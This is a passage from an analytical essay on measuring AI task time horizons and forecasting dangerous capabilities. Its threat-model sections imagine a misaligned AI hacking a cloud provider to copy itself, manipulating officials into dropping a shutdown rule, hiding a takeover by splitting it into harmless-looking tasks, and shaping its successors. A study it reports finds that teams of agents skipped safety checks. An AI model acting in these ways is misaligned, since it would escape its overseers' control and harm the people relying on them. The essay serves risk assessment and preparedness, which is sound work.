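Six minutes to 3.2 hours is a 32-fold increase. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon would grow less than threefold in the roughly eight months between the two sets of models. Most of the jump must therefore come from differences between the studies, and an analyst who drew a trend through the two figures would greatly overestimate the growth rate.

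Horizons for hacking also depend on how much computation the tester allows. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it use ten million tokens per task instead of two million. An attacker with money can buy the larger budget, so the higher figure is more relevant for judging danger. Testers can also define separate horizons for other conditions. *Estimating No-CoT task-completion time horizons* (2026), for example, covers models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning.

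The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of hacking tasks, and timed experts on more than a third of them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that 80% horizons doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Three months before that estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. AISI calculates a comparable figure of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, so hacking and software skills have been improving at about the same pace.

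AISI's tasks then became too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI has therefore also tested models on attacks against whole simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 14 hours. The best run by any model released up to February 2026 completed 22 steps, which would take an expert about six hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and finished a second network attack that no model had completed before. The 14-hour attack could now serve as a test task near that model's 50% horizon, but one task is too few to fit a curve.

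Nobody was defending these networks, and each attack began with the intruder already inside. The attacks show that models can carry out a long sequence of technical steps, but not how a model would do against a security team.

These abilities also spread to models that anyone can download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best such model it tested, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, and that it did relatively worse on the long network attacks than on the short tasks. A developer can't withdraw a downloadable model or monitor everyone who runs it, so for some threats its horizon matters more than the longer horizon of a closely monitored model.

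### Computer use

Almost any plan involving banks, employers or online shops might require computer use. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gave an early example of how far AI's computer use lagged behind some of its other abilities. People took a median of 112 seconds on tasks in the OSWorld benchmark and succeeded on about 73% of them, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take people days to read.

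Models have since nearly mastered those short tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* showed Claude Fable 5 at 86% and the top agent at 90%.

Longer tasks are still hard for AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a written guide, take amounts from messy receipts, check them against emails and bank records, react to a new email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

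The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. On tasks shorter than 45 minutes, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24%, and no model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. The agents could mostly click and type correctly, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking and didn't check their work. In 2025, by contrast, METR had suggested that poor tools might explain the short horizon, because most failures in a sample from the original benchmark involved clicking in the wrong place.

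METR's shortcut gives a rough horizon from either benchmark. The older tasks take about two minutes, and Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on them corresponds to a horizon of about 13 minutes. If the new tasks under 45 minutes typically take half an hour, a 22% success rate corresponds to about 7 minutes. The software horizon of Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, was 12 hours, which is 55 to 100 times as long. The gap was therefore about as wide in mid-2026 as in METR's 2025 study, even though scores on the short tasks had doubled.

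### Paid work in general

In software, hacking and computer use, longer tasks are usually harder. The largest study of other work found a much weaker link between length and difficulty. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, limiting the set to those with a substantial written component. They had 41 models attempt examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work rated the answers more than 60,000 times. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

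The title contrasts two ways that AI could spread through the economy. If success falls steeply with task length, each new model can suddenly do a range of tasks that the last one failed, and AI hits workers who had felt safe like a crashing wave. If success falls gently, AI spreads like a tide, with each model doing slightly better on tasks of every length.

Mertens and colleagues found that 60% of answers were acceptable across all the models, and that a task ten times as long lowered that rate by only 6.6 percentage points, to about 53%. When they refitted METR's software data in the same way, the decline was four times as steep. At that slope, a 60% success rate would fall to about 34% on tasks ten times as long.

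On such a flat curve, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in the time horizon. The 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, so a model that could do 100-hour tasks half the time would have an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Raising the success rate from 60% to 62% doubles the horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's results, but failure rates took more than two years to halve. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate. METR's rule would lead to the same choice, because doubling the length of one of these tasks raises the odds of failure by about 8%, far below METR's cut-off of 28%.

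The study's curve was nearly as flat for computing and mathematical jobs as it was on average. If length failed to predict difficulty only outside software, the curve for those jobs should have been steeper, so the type of test may matter as much as the type of work. Models received all the information they needed in the prompt and had to answer in 700 words or fewer. The computing and mathematical tasks took people about 20 hours on average. Raters who read a short answer to a programming task that long can't run it to find the mistake that breaks it, as METR's scoring programs can. If raters miss more errors in long tasks, the curve will look too flat.

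Mertens and colleagues think the word limit would, if anything, have hurt models on long tasks and made the curve steeper. They also found that wrong estimates of human time could explain the difference from METR's results only if the typical estimate were off by a factor of 5.5. They suspect the main cause is that METR's tasks have more definite right answers.

A horizon measured on software may not carry over to sales or management. Nguyen and Fithian argue that a horizon is useful only if the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty, and that people should check this whenever they apply the method to a new kind of work. In the survey, about half of the job families showed no clear relationship between the two. Legal work was one of them, and the models had their lowest success rate there, at 50%, for reasons other than task length.

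### Persuasion, negotiation and running an organisation

No one seems to have published a usable time horizon for persuasion, negotiation or running an organisation, although many takeover scenarios rely on all three. METR noted in its 2025 comparison that its benchmarks mostly left out the key skills of managers and nurses, who have two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States. Mertens and colleagues included written tasks from management and sales, such as writing a sales email, but excluded work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people, such as dealing with the customer's reply.

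Such work is hard to time because other people determine how long it takes. Suppose one wage negotiation lasts an afternoon and another lasts three months. The longer one may have required more skill, or the employer may have been waiting for its quarterly results. A negotiator might also drag out the talks on purpose, in which case their length depends on how patient the other side is.

Scoring is no easier. A canvasser who talks to a voter for ten minutes might win their vote, but the voter might have voted that way anyway. To measure the canvasser's effect, a researcher has to compare many voters who met the canvasser with many who didn't. This gives an average, whereas METR's method needs a pass or a fail for each attempt.

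Running an organisation is also hard to measure because evaluators can observe too few attempts. They can run a model a thousand times on short programming tasks, but they can't have it run a thousand hospitals for five years each. They could simulate a hospital, but the simulated staff would follow the designers' or another AI model's predictions of how real staff behave.

Evaluators can still measure these skills in other ways. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence, alongside hacking and biology, among the areas that two years of government testing covered. Evaluators can count how often a model changes people's minds and compare that with how often a skilled person does. The result is useful, but it can't go on METR's chart because it isn't a length of time.

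### Three rules for choosing

One way to choose the domain is to find the system's weakest skill among those a plan requires. If a system has to break into a bank and then talk its way past an auditor, skill at the break-in won't help it with the auditor. METR similarly says that the date of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills that AI acquires.

The weakest skill in this sense isn't always the one with the shortest horizon. Suppose a plan needs two minutes of computer use and 200 hours of programming, and a model's horizon is ten minutes for computer use and 27 hours for programming. Programming limits the plan, even though its horizon is much longer, because the model can already do the computer use that the plan requires.

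An analyst could instead measure the horizon on a system's strongest skill, if that skill can replace the others. In the computer-use tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections between programs, where a person would mostly have clicked through menus. It did well on tasks with structured interfaces, but less well when important information appeared only on the screen. A system may also be able to work around a missing skill entirely, for example by stealing a password it can't persuade an employee to reveal, or by hiring someone to earn money it can't earn itself.

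Others would first measure the horizon on AI research, because a system that is good at it could help improve every other skill. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so this is no longer hypothetical. However, even very fast research doesn't give a system a skill until someone has trained and tested the improved version.

### A plan led by hacking

Suppose a misaligned system tries to break into a cloud company, copy itself onto the company's machines and keep running there. A skilled team would need 120 hours for the break-in. The system also has to open accounts on ordinary websites, pay for services and evade the security staff.

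The choice of horizon changes the picture a great deal, even for models from the first half of 2026.

| Horizon used | Length | How many times longer the break-in is | Time to close the gap, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (METR) | 12 hours | 10 | 12 months |
| Hacking, smaller budget (Clark) | 3.2 hours | 38 | 19 months |
| Computer use (rough estimate) | 10 minutes | 720 | 34 months |

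The plan doesn't need 120 hours of clicking, so it would be a mistake to use the computer-use horizon just because it is the shortest, and to conclude from it that the danger is almost three years away. The system could send commands directly to many of the services it needed, and it could run on machines it had already broken into instead of renting new ones. Programming skill can replace most of the system's weaker skill at computer use.

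The best starting point is therefore the hacking horizon, measured with as large a budget as an attacker could afford. With that budget, the gap for GPT-5.3 Codex was about 11-fold, close to the figure from the software horizon. But technical skill isn't enough, because the system also has to deal with defenders who notice it and respond. Neither Lyptus's horizons nor AISI's undefended networks show how well it would do that. An analyst should use the hacking horizon to judge when the break-in becomes feasible, and a separate exercise against a real security team to judge whether the system would keep operating once defenders respond.

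AI research would probably shorten this timetable more than most others, because a research system could try many ways of training a model to hack and keep the one whose models broke into test networks most often. If AI research accelerates, defenders therefore have reason to prepare earlier than the hacking trend alone suggests.

### A plan led by influence

Now suppose the system is an adviser in a government ministry and is trying to get officials to drop a rule that lets them shut it down. Over a year of writing briefings, answering questions and drafting speeches, it presents the rule as expensive and outdated, favours the arguments of officials who agree, and makes the ministry more dependent on it.

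The skills that matter most here are judging people and winning their trust, and nobody has measured a horizon for either. If an analyst leaves them out for that reason, the remaining figures will be precise but mostly irrelevant. Treating them as zero would make every system look safe. Models may be strong at skills that nobody has measured. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, 63% of models' answers on written sales tasks were acceptable, compared with 56% on computing and mathematical tasks.

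Strong technical skill helps only partly. By breaking into email accounts, the system could learn what each official wants to hear, or find material for blackmail. But hacking can't make the officials trust it, and they would probably keep the rule if anyone discovered the intrusion. The system's software horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether it could carry out this plan. Even a system with a short horizon might succeed, since each briefing might take a person only an hour to write.

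Improvements from AI research would also arrive less predictably. To train a more persuasive adviser, researchers have to test which version persuades people better, which is slow because people take time to change their minds. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could collect reactions quickly, but those reactions don't show whether a minister will still trust the system after a year.

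For this plan, the weakest-skill rule correctly picks out the ability to win and keep officials' trust, but no time horizon can measure that ability. A ministry could test it more directly by giving some teams an AI adviser and others a human one for several weeks. Both advisers would secretly be told to push a harmless policy, and the ministry would compare how many officials in each group came to support it and how many noticed the pressure.

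## Long unbroken work and work that can be divided

Some year-long projects require a horizon much shorter than a year, as the adviser's hour-long briefings show. This may be true when the work is decomposable, meaning that workers can do the parts separately and combine them afterwards.

Ngo ended his scale at one year because he thought longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always split into subtasks "that don't require full global context". *Clarifying and predicting AGI* doesn't explain why this wouldn't also be true of projects longer than a month or a day. If it were, a system that could do day-long tasks could do nearly everything, and the top of his scale would be redundant.

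His own example suggests one answer. Ken Ribet showed in 1986 that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from part of another conjecture, and Wiles then proved that part. Although the work divides neatly between them in hindsight, nobody could have assigned those two jobs in 1980, because finding the division was a large part of the work.

The time needed to hand work over also limits how finely people can divide a project. Suppose each handover takes an hour, half for writing notes and half for reading them. That adds 0.05% to a part that takes a working year and 12.5% to a part that takes eight hours. For a ten-minute part, the handover would take six times as long as the work itself.

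The limit may be much lower for AI systems, because they read notes in seconds. Finnveden (2023) pointed out in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* that a model can take in a whole text in parallel. It could split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought, read all the results almost at once and then split again.

### The longest part that one mind must hold together

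Suppose a town wants to digitise 50,000 paper files, and each takes 12 minutes. That is 10,000 hours of labour, or about three months for 20 clerks. Before they start, one archivist has to spend 40 hours designing the index, which she can't share out because every category affects the others. An AI system with a reliable horizon of 40 hours could do the whole project, since the index is the longest part that can't be divided among workers.

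Byrnes's month or two of lidar design is the opposite case, because its value came from the connections between his concepts. If eight engineers had spent a week each on it, each would have understood an eighth of the device, and none could have said immediately how a weaker laser would affect the rest of it.

A time horizon should be compared with the length of the longest unbroken part of the work, because METR measures tasks that nobody could trivially split. Total labour and elapsed time can both be far longer. Ngo's (t,n) notation gives the number of people and the time they have, but not how the work is divided among them.

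This length isn't a fixed property of a project. Good notes and clear standards shorten it, and a poor plan lengthens it.

### A year of work in 250 parts

Suppose a 2,000-hour project splits into 250 parts of eight hours, and an AI system gets each part right 90% of the time. If nobody checks the parts and a single bad one ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.9<sup>250</sup>, or about 4 in a trillion. If someone catches every error and has the system redo that part, each part takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so all 250 parts take about 278 attempts.

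If only the finished project were checked, the system would have to repeat the year of work about 275 billion times, on average, to produce one version without errors.

Real checkers miss some errors, and the project is very sensitive to how many.

| Share of bad parts that the checker catches | Average number of attempts | Chance that the finished project has no bad part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 4 in a trillion |
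| 50% | 263 | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 275 | 6% |
| 99% | 277 | 76% |
| All | 278 | 100% |

The amount of work hardly changes from row to row, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the checker. Checking also has to be quick. At half an hour per attempt, 278 checks take 139 hours, a small fraction of the project's 2,000. If the only way to check a part is to do it again, the checks take 2,224 hours, and the checker might as well have done the project alone.

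A less capable system than the one in this example would also suffice. On the illustrative logistic curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 74% of eight-hour tasks, so with perfect checking it would need about 338 attempts. By this arithmetic, public models could already do a year of the kind of work METR tests.

That is too optimistic, because a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. If the model can never do five of the 250 parts, someone has to split those five again or do them by hand. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

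Parts can also be correct on their own and still not fit together. A project with 250 parts has 31,125 possible pairs, and a checker who looks at one part at a time won't notice that two of them measure distance in different units. Good planners reduce this problem by limiting how many parts depend on each other, but they have to understand the whole project to do that.

### Ten minutes per person

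Before AI agents could do such work, the research nonprofit Ought ran tests with people on "factored cognition", which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions that someone can answer without knowing the larger problem.

In 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles for Ought. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code so far, make some progress and pass everything on. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In a total of 48 hours of work, the volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

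Some puzzles failed because few people worked on them; only 25 had more than five players. But on one puzzle, 41 players spent a total of almost seven hours and didn't finish. One wrong line of code remained at the end, probably because ten minutes was too short for a player to understand the program well enough to find it.

One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full puzzle. Ought warned that the players were inexperienced and might have learned to divide the work better, so the result doesn't establish a firm limit on what a relay can do.

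Ought later tried dividing up the checking as well. It showed each participant one step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some of the bad arguments, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Dividing work into small parts doesn't help much if a checker needs to see all of it to tell which parts are wrong, so the 250-part project could have the same problem if its checks require judgment.

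### Software built by teams of agents

By 2026, AI agents were successfully dividing far larger projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build Linux, a very large operating system, for three types of processor.

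A programmer who finished 100 lines per working day would need four years to write that much code. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours. By these rough estimates, the project was more than 600 times as long as the model's horizon. An expert might have written a shorter compiler in less time, but probably not in 12 hours.

The compiler had unusually good checks because programmers have spent decades writing test programs for compilers, and Carlini found that the approach needed a nearly perfect automatic checker. Building the rest of the environment the agents worked in was also hard. According to the Ars Technica article *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, he found that long test reports made the agents lose track of what they were doing, so he had the tests print only a few lines. The agents would also run tests for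 hours without making progress, so he added a fast mode that ran 1% of the tests.

Better models also helped, so the ability of each agent still mattered even though the work was divided. Carlini reported that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) explains that planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Fortune (2026) says that the researchers mostly got the persistence and teamwork they were hoping for.

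Days later, one engineer working with one agent built a solid basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. Willison had expected a browser to require a large team of agents and millions of lines. The two browsers may not have had the same features, but the comparison shows why a team's labour is a poor measure of what a project required, since some of that labour results from the team's size. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that Cursor later cut this waste. When Cursor's old and new systems each built a database program from scratch, better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

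People still handled the longest parts of many such projects. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes a five-month project at OpenAI in which agents wrote every line of a product, in about a tenth of the time writing it by hand would have taken. His summary was "Humans steer. Agents execute." InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports on another OpenAI product with no human-written code, the advertising system in ChatGPT. Its builders relied on several layers of testing, still reviewed the agents' changes in batches, and ran into sloppy code and unsafe actions by the agents.

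Chris Lattner, who has created several programming languages and compiler tools, drew a similar conclusion from Carlini's compiler. In his review, which Willison summarises in *The Claude C Compiler*, he argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates writing code. These projects are strong evidence that agents with short horizons can complete long projects when someone else supplies the goal, the tests and much of the design, but much weaker evidence that the agents could supply those things themselves.

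### Why teams of agents check less

The calculation for the 250 parts holds only if somebody looks for errors. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents look for errors less often in a team than alone.

A single agent and a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% of the cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could do both, and the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

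The teams mostly made worse choices than the single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

More capable models didn't always have wider gaps. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the same team behaved on another job.

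Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, each group member's tendency to leave a problem to the others. In the sepsis job, teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it once they noticed. Single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases across the five models, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news job.

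An AI model labelled the behaviours after being given the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels, but it had to support each one with a quotation. The pattern also fits the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of those runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of these cases no agent acted on it.

Having agents review each other's work often didn't help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to give one coder responsibility for safety and permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

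A company that uses agent teams needs to make someone responsible for the result. A group of misaligned agents would have the same weakness, and its plot could fail because each agent assumed that another had checked it. But one agent with a clear role and a short document largely removed the weakness here, so it isn't a lasting protection against takeover.

### Many copies or one good plan

People who expect AI takeover to be feasible early often point to how many copies of a model its developer could run. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer with enough computing power to train the model can run a great many copies of it.

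Finnveden calculated how many copies of a model could run on the computers that trained it. Training a model with p parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 60p times as much computation as producing one token, so computers that spent a year training the model could produce about 60p tokens in the next year. In his example, a quarter of the world's AI computing power in 2023 could train a model with about 11 trillion parameters in a year. The same computers could then produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies working at 50 tokens per second.

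He concluded that AI would change the world through huge amounts of mediocre or specialised thinking before any single system was broadly better than human experts. Copies of an AI would split problems into small tasks, think for a long time, or generate many solutions and pick the best. He thought this had a safety advantage, because people can follow a mediocre thinker's individual steps more easily than a brilliant thinker's leaps.

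This depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, humans would continue to do most AI research until AI systems became good enough, and would then fall behind by a huge margin. Finnveden also doubted that tasks would divide well enough to use so many copies efficiently.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued in his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated. Using Cotra's estimates, he calculated that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces.

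However, Karnofsky's copies can each do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, including month-long projects. His argument shows that takeover may not require superintelligence, but not that many systems with eight-hour horizons would be enough, which is closer to what Finnveden's assumption implies.

On the opposing view, takeover depends on a coherent long-range plan, and adding more copies of an AI can't make up for the lack of one. Doing every part perfectly achieves nothing if the overall plan is bad. Some steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many copies are available. And when governments respond, someone has to understand the whole plan to know which parts still make sense.

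In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve AI systems coordinating with each other, for example across different companies. He still thought people would be in great trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

He also described a plan that needs hardly any labour, in which a misaligned system behaves well for years while people put it in charge of more and more. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a newer model might replace the system before it acted, and might not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could set a deadline, and suggested that the system might try to make its successors more like itself. One human conspirator can hold on to a plan for ten years, but a plan that outlasts several generations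 of models continues only if each generation passes it on.

The software projects support Finnveden's view for work with a good automatic check, but people set the goals in those projects, so they don't settle who makes the plan. The two views are also easy to combine. If a campaign takes two million hours of labour and a single coordinator spends 300 of them making and revising the plan, the coordinator needs a horizon of about 300 hours and the workers need only short ones.

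If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon will reach 300 hours in about a year and two million hours in nearly five. An analyst who used the total labour would overestimate the time available by about four years. But the trend was measured on technical tasks with checkable results, and a coordinator's work is mostly judgment about opponents, so even the one-year estimate could be too early.

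### Dividing a takeover, and keeping it secret

The kinds of work that a takeover might involve divide very differently.

| Work | How well it divides | What one system still has to hold together |
|---|---|---|
| Searching many programs for flaws | Very well, because each search stands alone and is easy to check | Almost nothing |
| Earning money from many small jobs | Well, because each job has a clear result | Accounts that don't contradict each other |
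| Persuading large numbers of people | Into separate conversations, but results are slow and hard to check | A consistent message |
| Keeping one official's trust for a year | Poorly, although good notes help | The history of the relationship |
| Choosing when to act and changing the plan | Hardly at all | Everything the others have learned |

A system with a short horizon and many copies would be most dangerous in the first two rows. A long horizon matters most in the last row, even though that row may involve the fewest hours of work.

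Dividing work makes it harder to keep secret, because each handover leaves a message or a file that somebody might notice. Each failed attempt that a copy has to redo also leaves one. If the 250-part project involved 278 handovers, the chance of discovery would be 24% if each had a 0.1% chance of alerting the developer, and 94% if each had a 1% chance. A single system that did all the work in one long session would avoid most of these messages, although a developer that monitors its reasoning could still catch it.

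The checking that makes it possible to divide work is also harder to do in secret. Carlini's agents could run a public set of tests as often as they liked. Agents preparing a takeover can't ask an outsider whether a forged document looks convincing, and they can't test a method against real investigators without revealing it to them.

Not every worker has to be part of the conspiracy, though. A worker doesn't need to know what a self-contained task is for, so a coordinator could give harmless-looking pieces to copies that would refuse the whole project. Srinivasan and colleagues cite work by Erik Jones and colleagues, who showed that people can combine individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither model can do reliably alone. A developer that inspects each request separately could miss such a project. Catching it requires checking how the requests fit together, and that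 check is also hard to divide.

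## Task length and the automation of AI research

AI research is easier to split into short tasks than a takeover is. A developer can test hundreds of small changes to a model separately, and most tests produce a score that staff can compare with the previous one. Systems with time horizons of a few hours can therefore help build more capable systems long before any system could run a research programme.

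Automating AI research gets special weight because it could supply the abilities that other threat models need. At the recent pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach 120 hours, the length of the break-in described earlier, in about eight months. If faster research doubled that pace, it would take about four months, leaving the security team half as long to prepare. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

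According to this argument, longer horizons let AI systems do more of the research, which speeds up progress and produces systems capable of takeover before anyone is ready for them. Any of these steps could fail. Research may need judgment that a horizon doesn't measure, researchers who work much faster may still have to wait for computers, and rapid progress in programming may not extend to strategy or persuasion.

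### Turning a horizon into a date

*AI 2027* made the best-known attempt to turn task lengths into a date. The key milestone in its 2025 forecast was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods was to guess the horizon such a system would need and extend METR's trend to that length. The guesses ranged from hours to centuries, so they affected the predicted date more than the trend did.

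Their other method started from RE-Bench, the seven machine learning problems that METR later included in its task suite. In 2024, METR had compared AI agents with human experts on these problems, giving both the same working time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, people scored twice as high as the best agent. People benefited much more from extra time, as one would expect if AI systems were weak at long tasks.

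The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, then added time for what the benchmark leaves out. Real engineers work in very large programs, often get no ready-made feedback, and handle several projects that affect each other. Adding some time seems right, because in a March 2026 check listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

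Horizon figures can also be evidence against rapid progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that very fast progress in 2025 might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Part of the change came from faster measured growth in time horizons. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, which brought his forecast forward by about six months at the four-month doubling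 time he was using.

By August, the group preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track the uplift minus one. If engineers go from 1.5 times their speed without AI to twice that speed, the gain doubles from 0.5 to 1. Three more doublings would make them nine times as fast as they would be without AI.

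Thomas Kwa at METR simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and got a much later date. His version, published in February 2026, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This standard is demanding, because even if people did the last 1% at their old speed, research could go almost 100 times faster than before.

In November, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast again, this time because of METR's study of Anthropic, which didn't rely on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

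| Forecast published | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The November forecast is hard to reconcile with the one from April. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 350 hours by the end of 2027, or two working months. The 80% horizon, if it is a fifth as long, would be about 70 hours. In April, Kokotajlo thought that automating coding alone would require an 80% horizon of a working year, nearly 30 times as long. Either horizons will soon grow much faster, or the April requirement was far too high, or the November date is too early, and the data so far are not enough to tell which.

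### Trials of people working with AI

Uplift may be a better guide than horizons, but it has been difficult to measure. METR (2025) ran the best-known trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. With the tools available from February to June 2025, AI made them about 20% slower, though they believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

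That result describes tools that are now old, and METR couldn't simply repeat the trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to join a second trial because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who would have gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken. METR still concluded that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data showed.

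Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but people may misjudge their own speed, as the developers did in 2025. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and they reported gains of roughly 1.4 to 2 times. A gain in value can be smaller than the gain in speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in an hour, when it would have taken a week by hand. If the display is only slightly useful, the researcher hasn't gained a week's worth of value.

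METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from 30 November 2026, has a neater design because all the participants used AI. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

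This is a large difference between two models, but the figure doesn't show how much faster people were than they would have been without AI. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Multiplying the two figures gives a speed-up of about 2.9 times over working without AI, if Opus 4.6 gave people roughly that 1.6-times speed-up and both figures apply to the same work. Neither assumption is safe. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind on which models do best.

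METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, longer than the pilot's session, so the model could often complete tasks of that session's length. A better model was still worth a lot to people in the pilot, and a horizon doesn't measure that benefit.

### Reports from inside the companies

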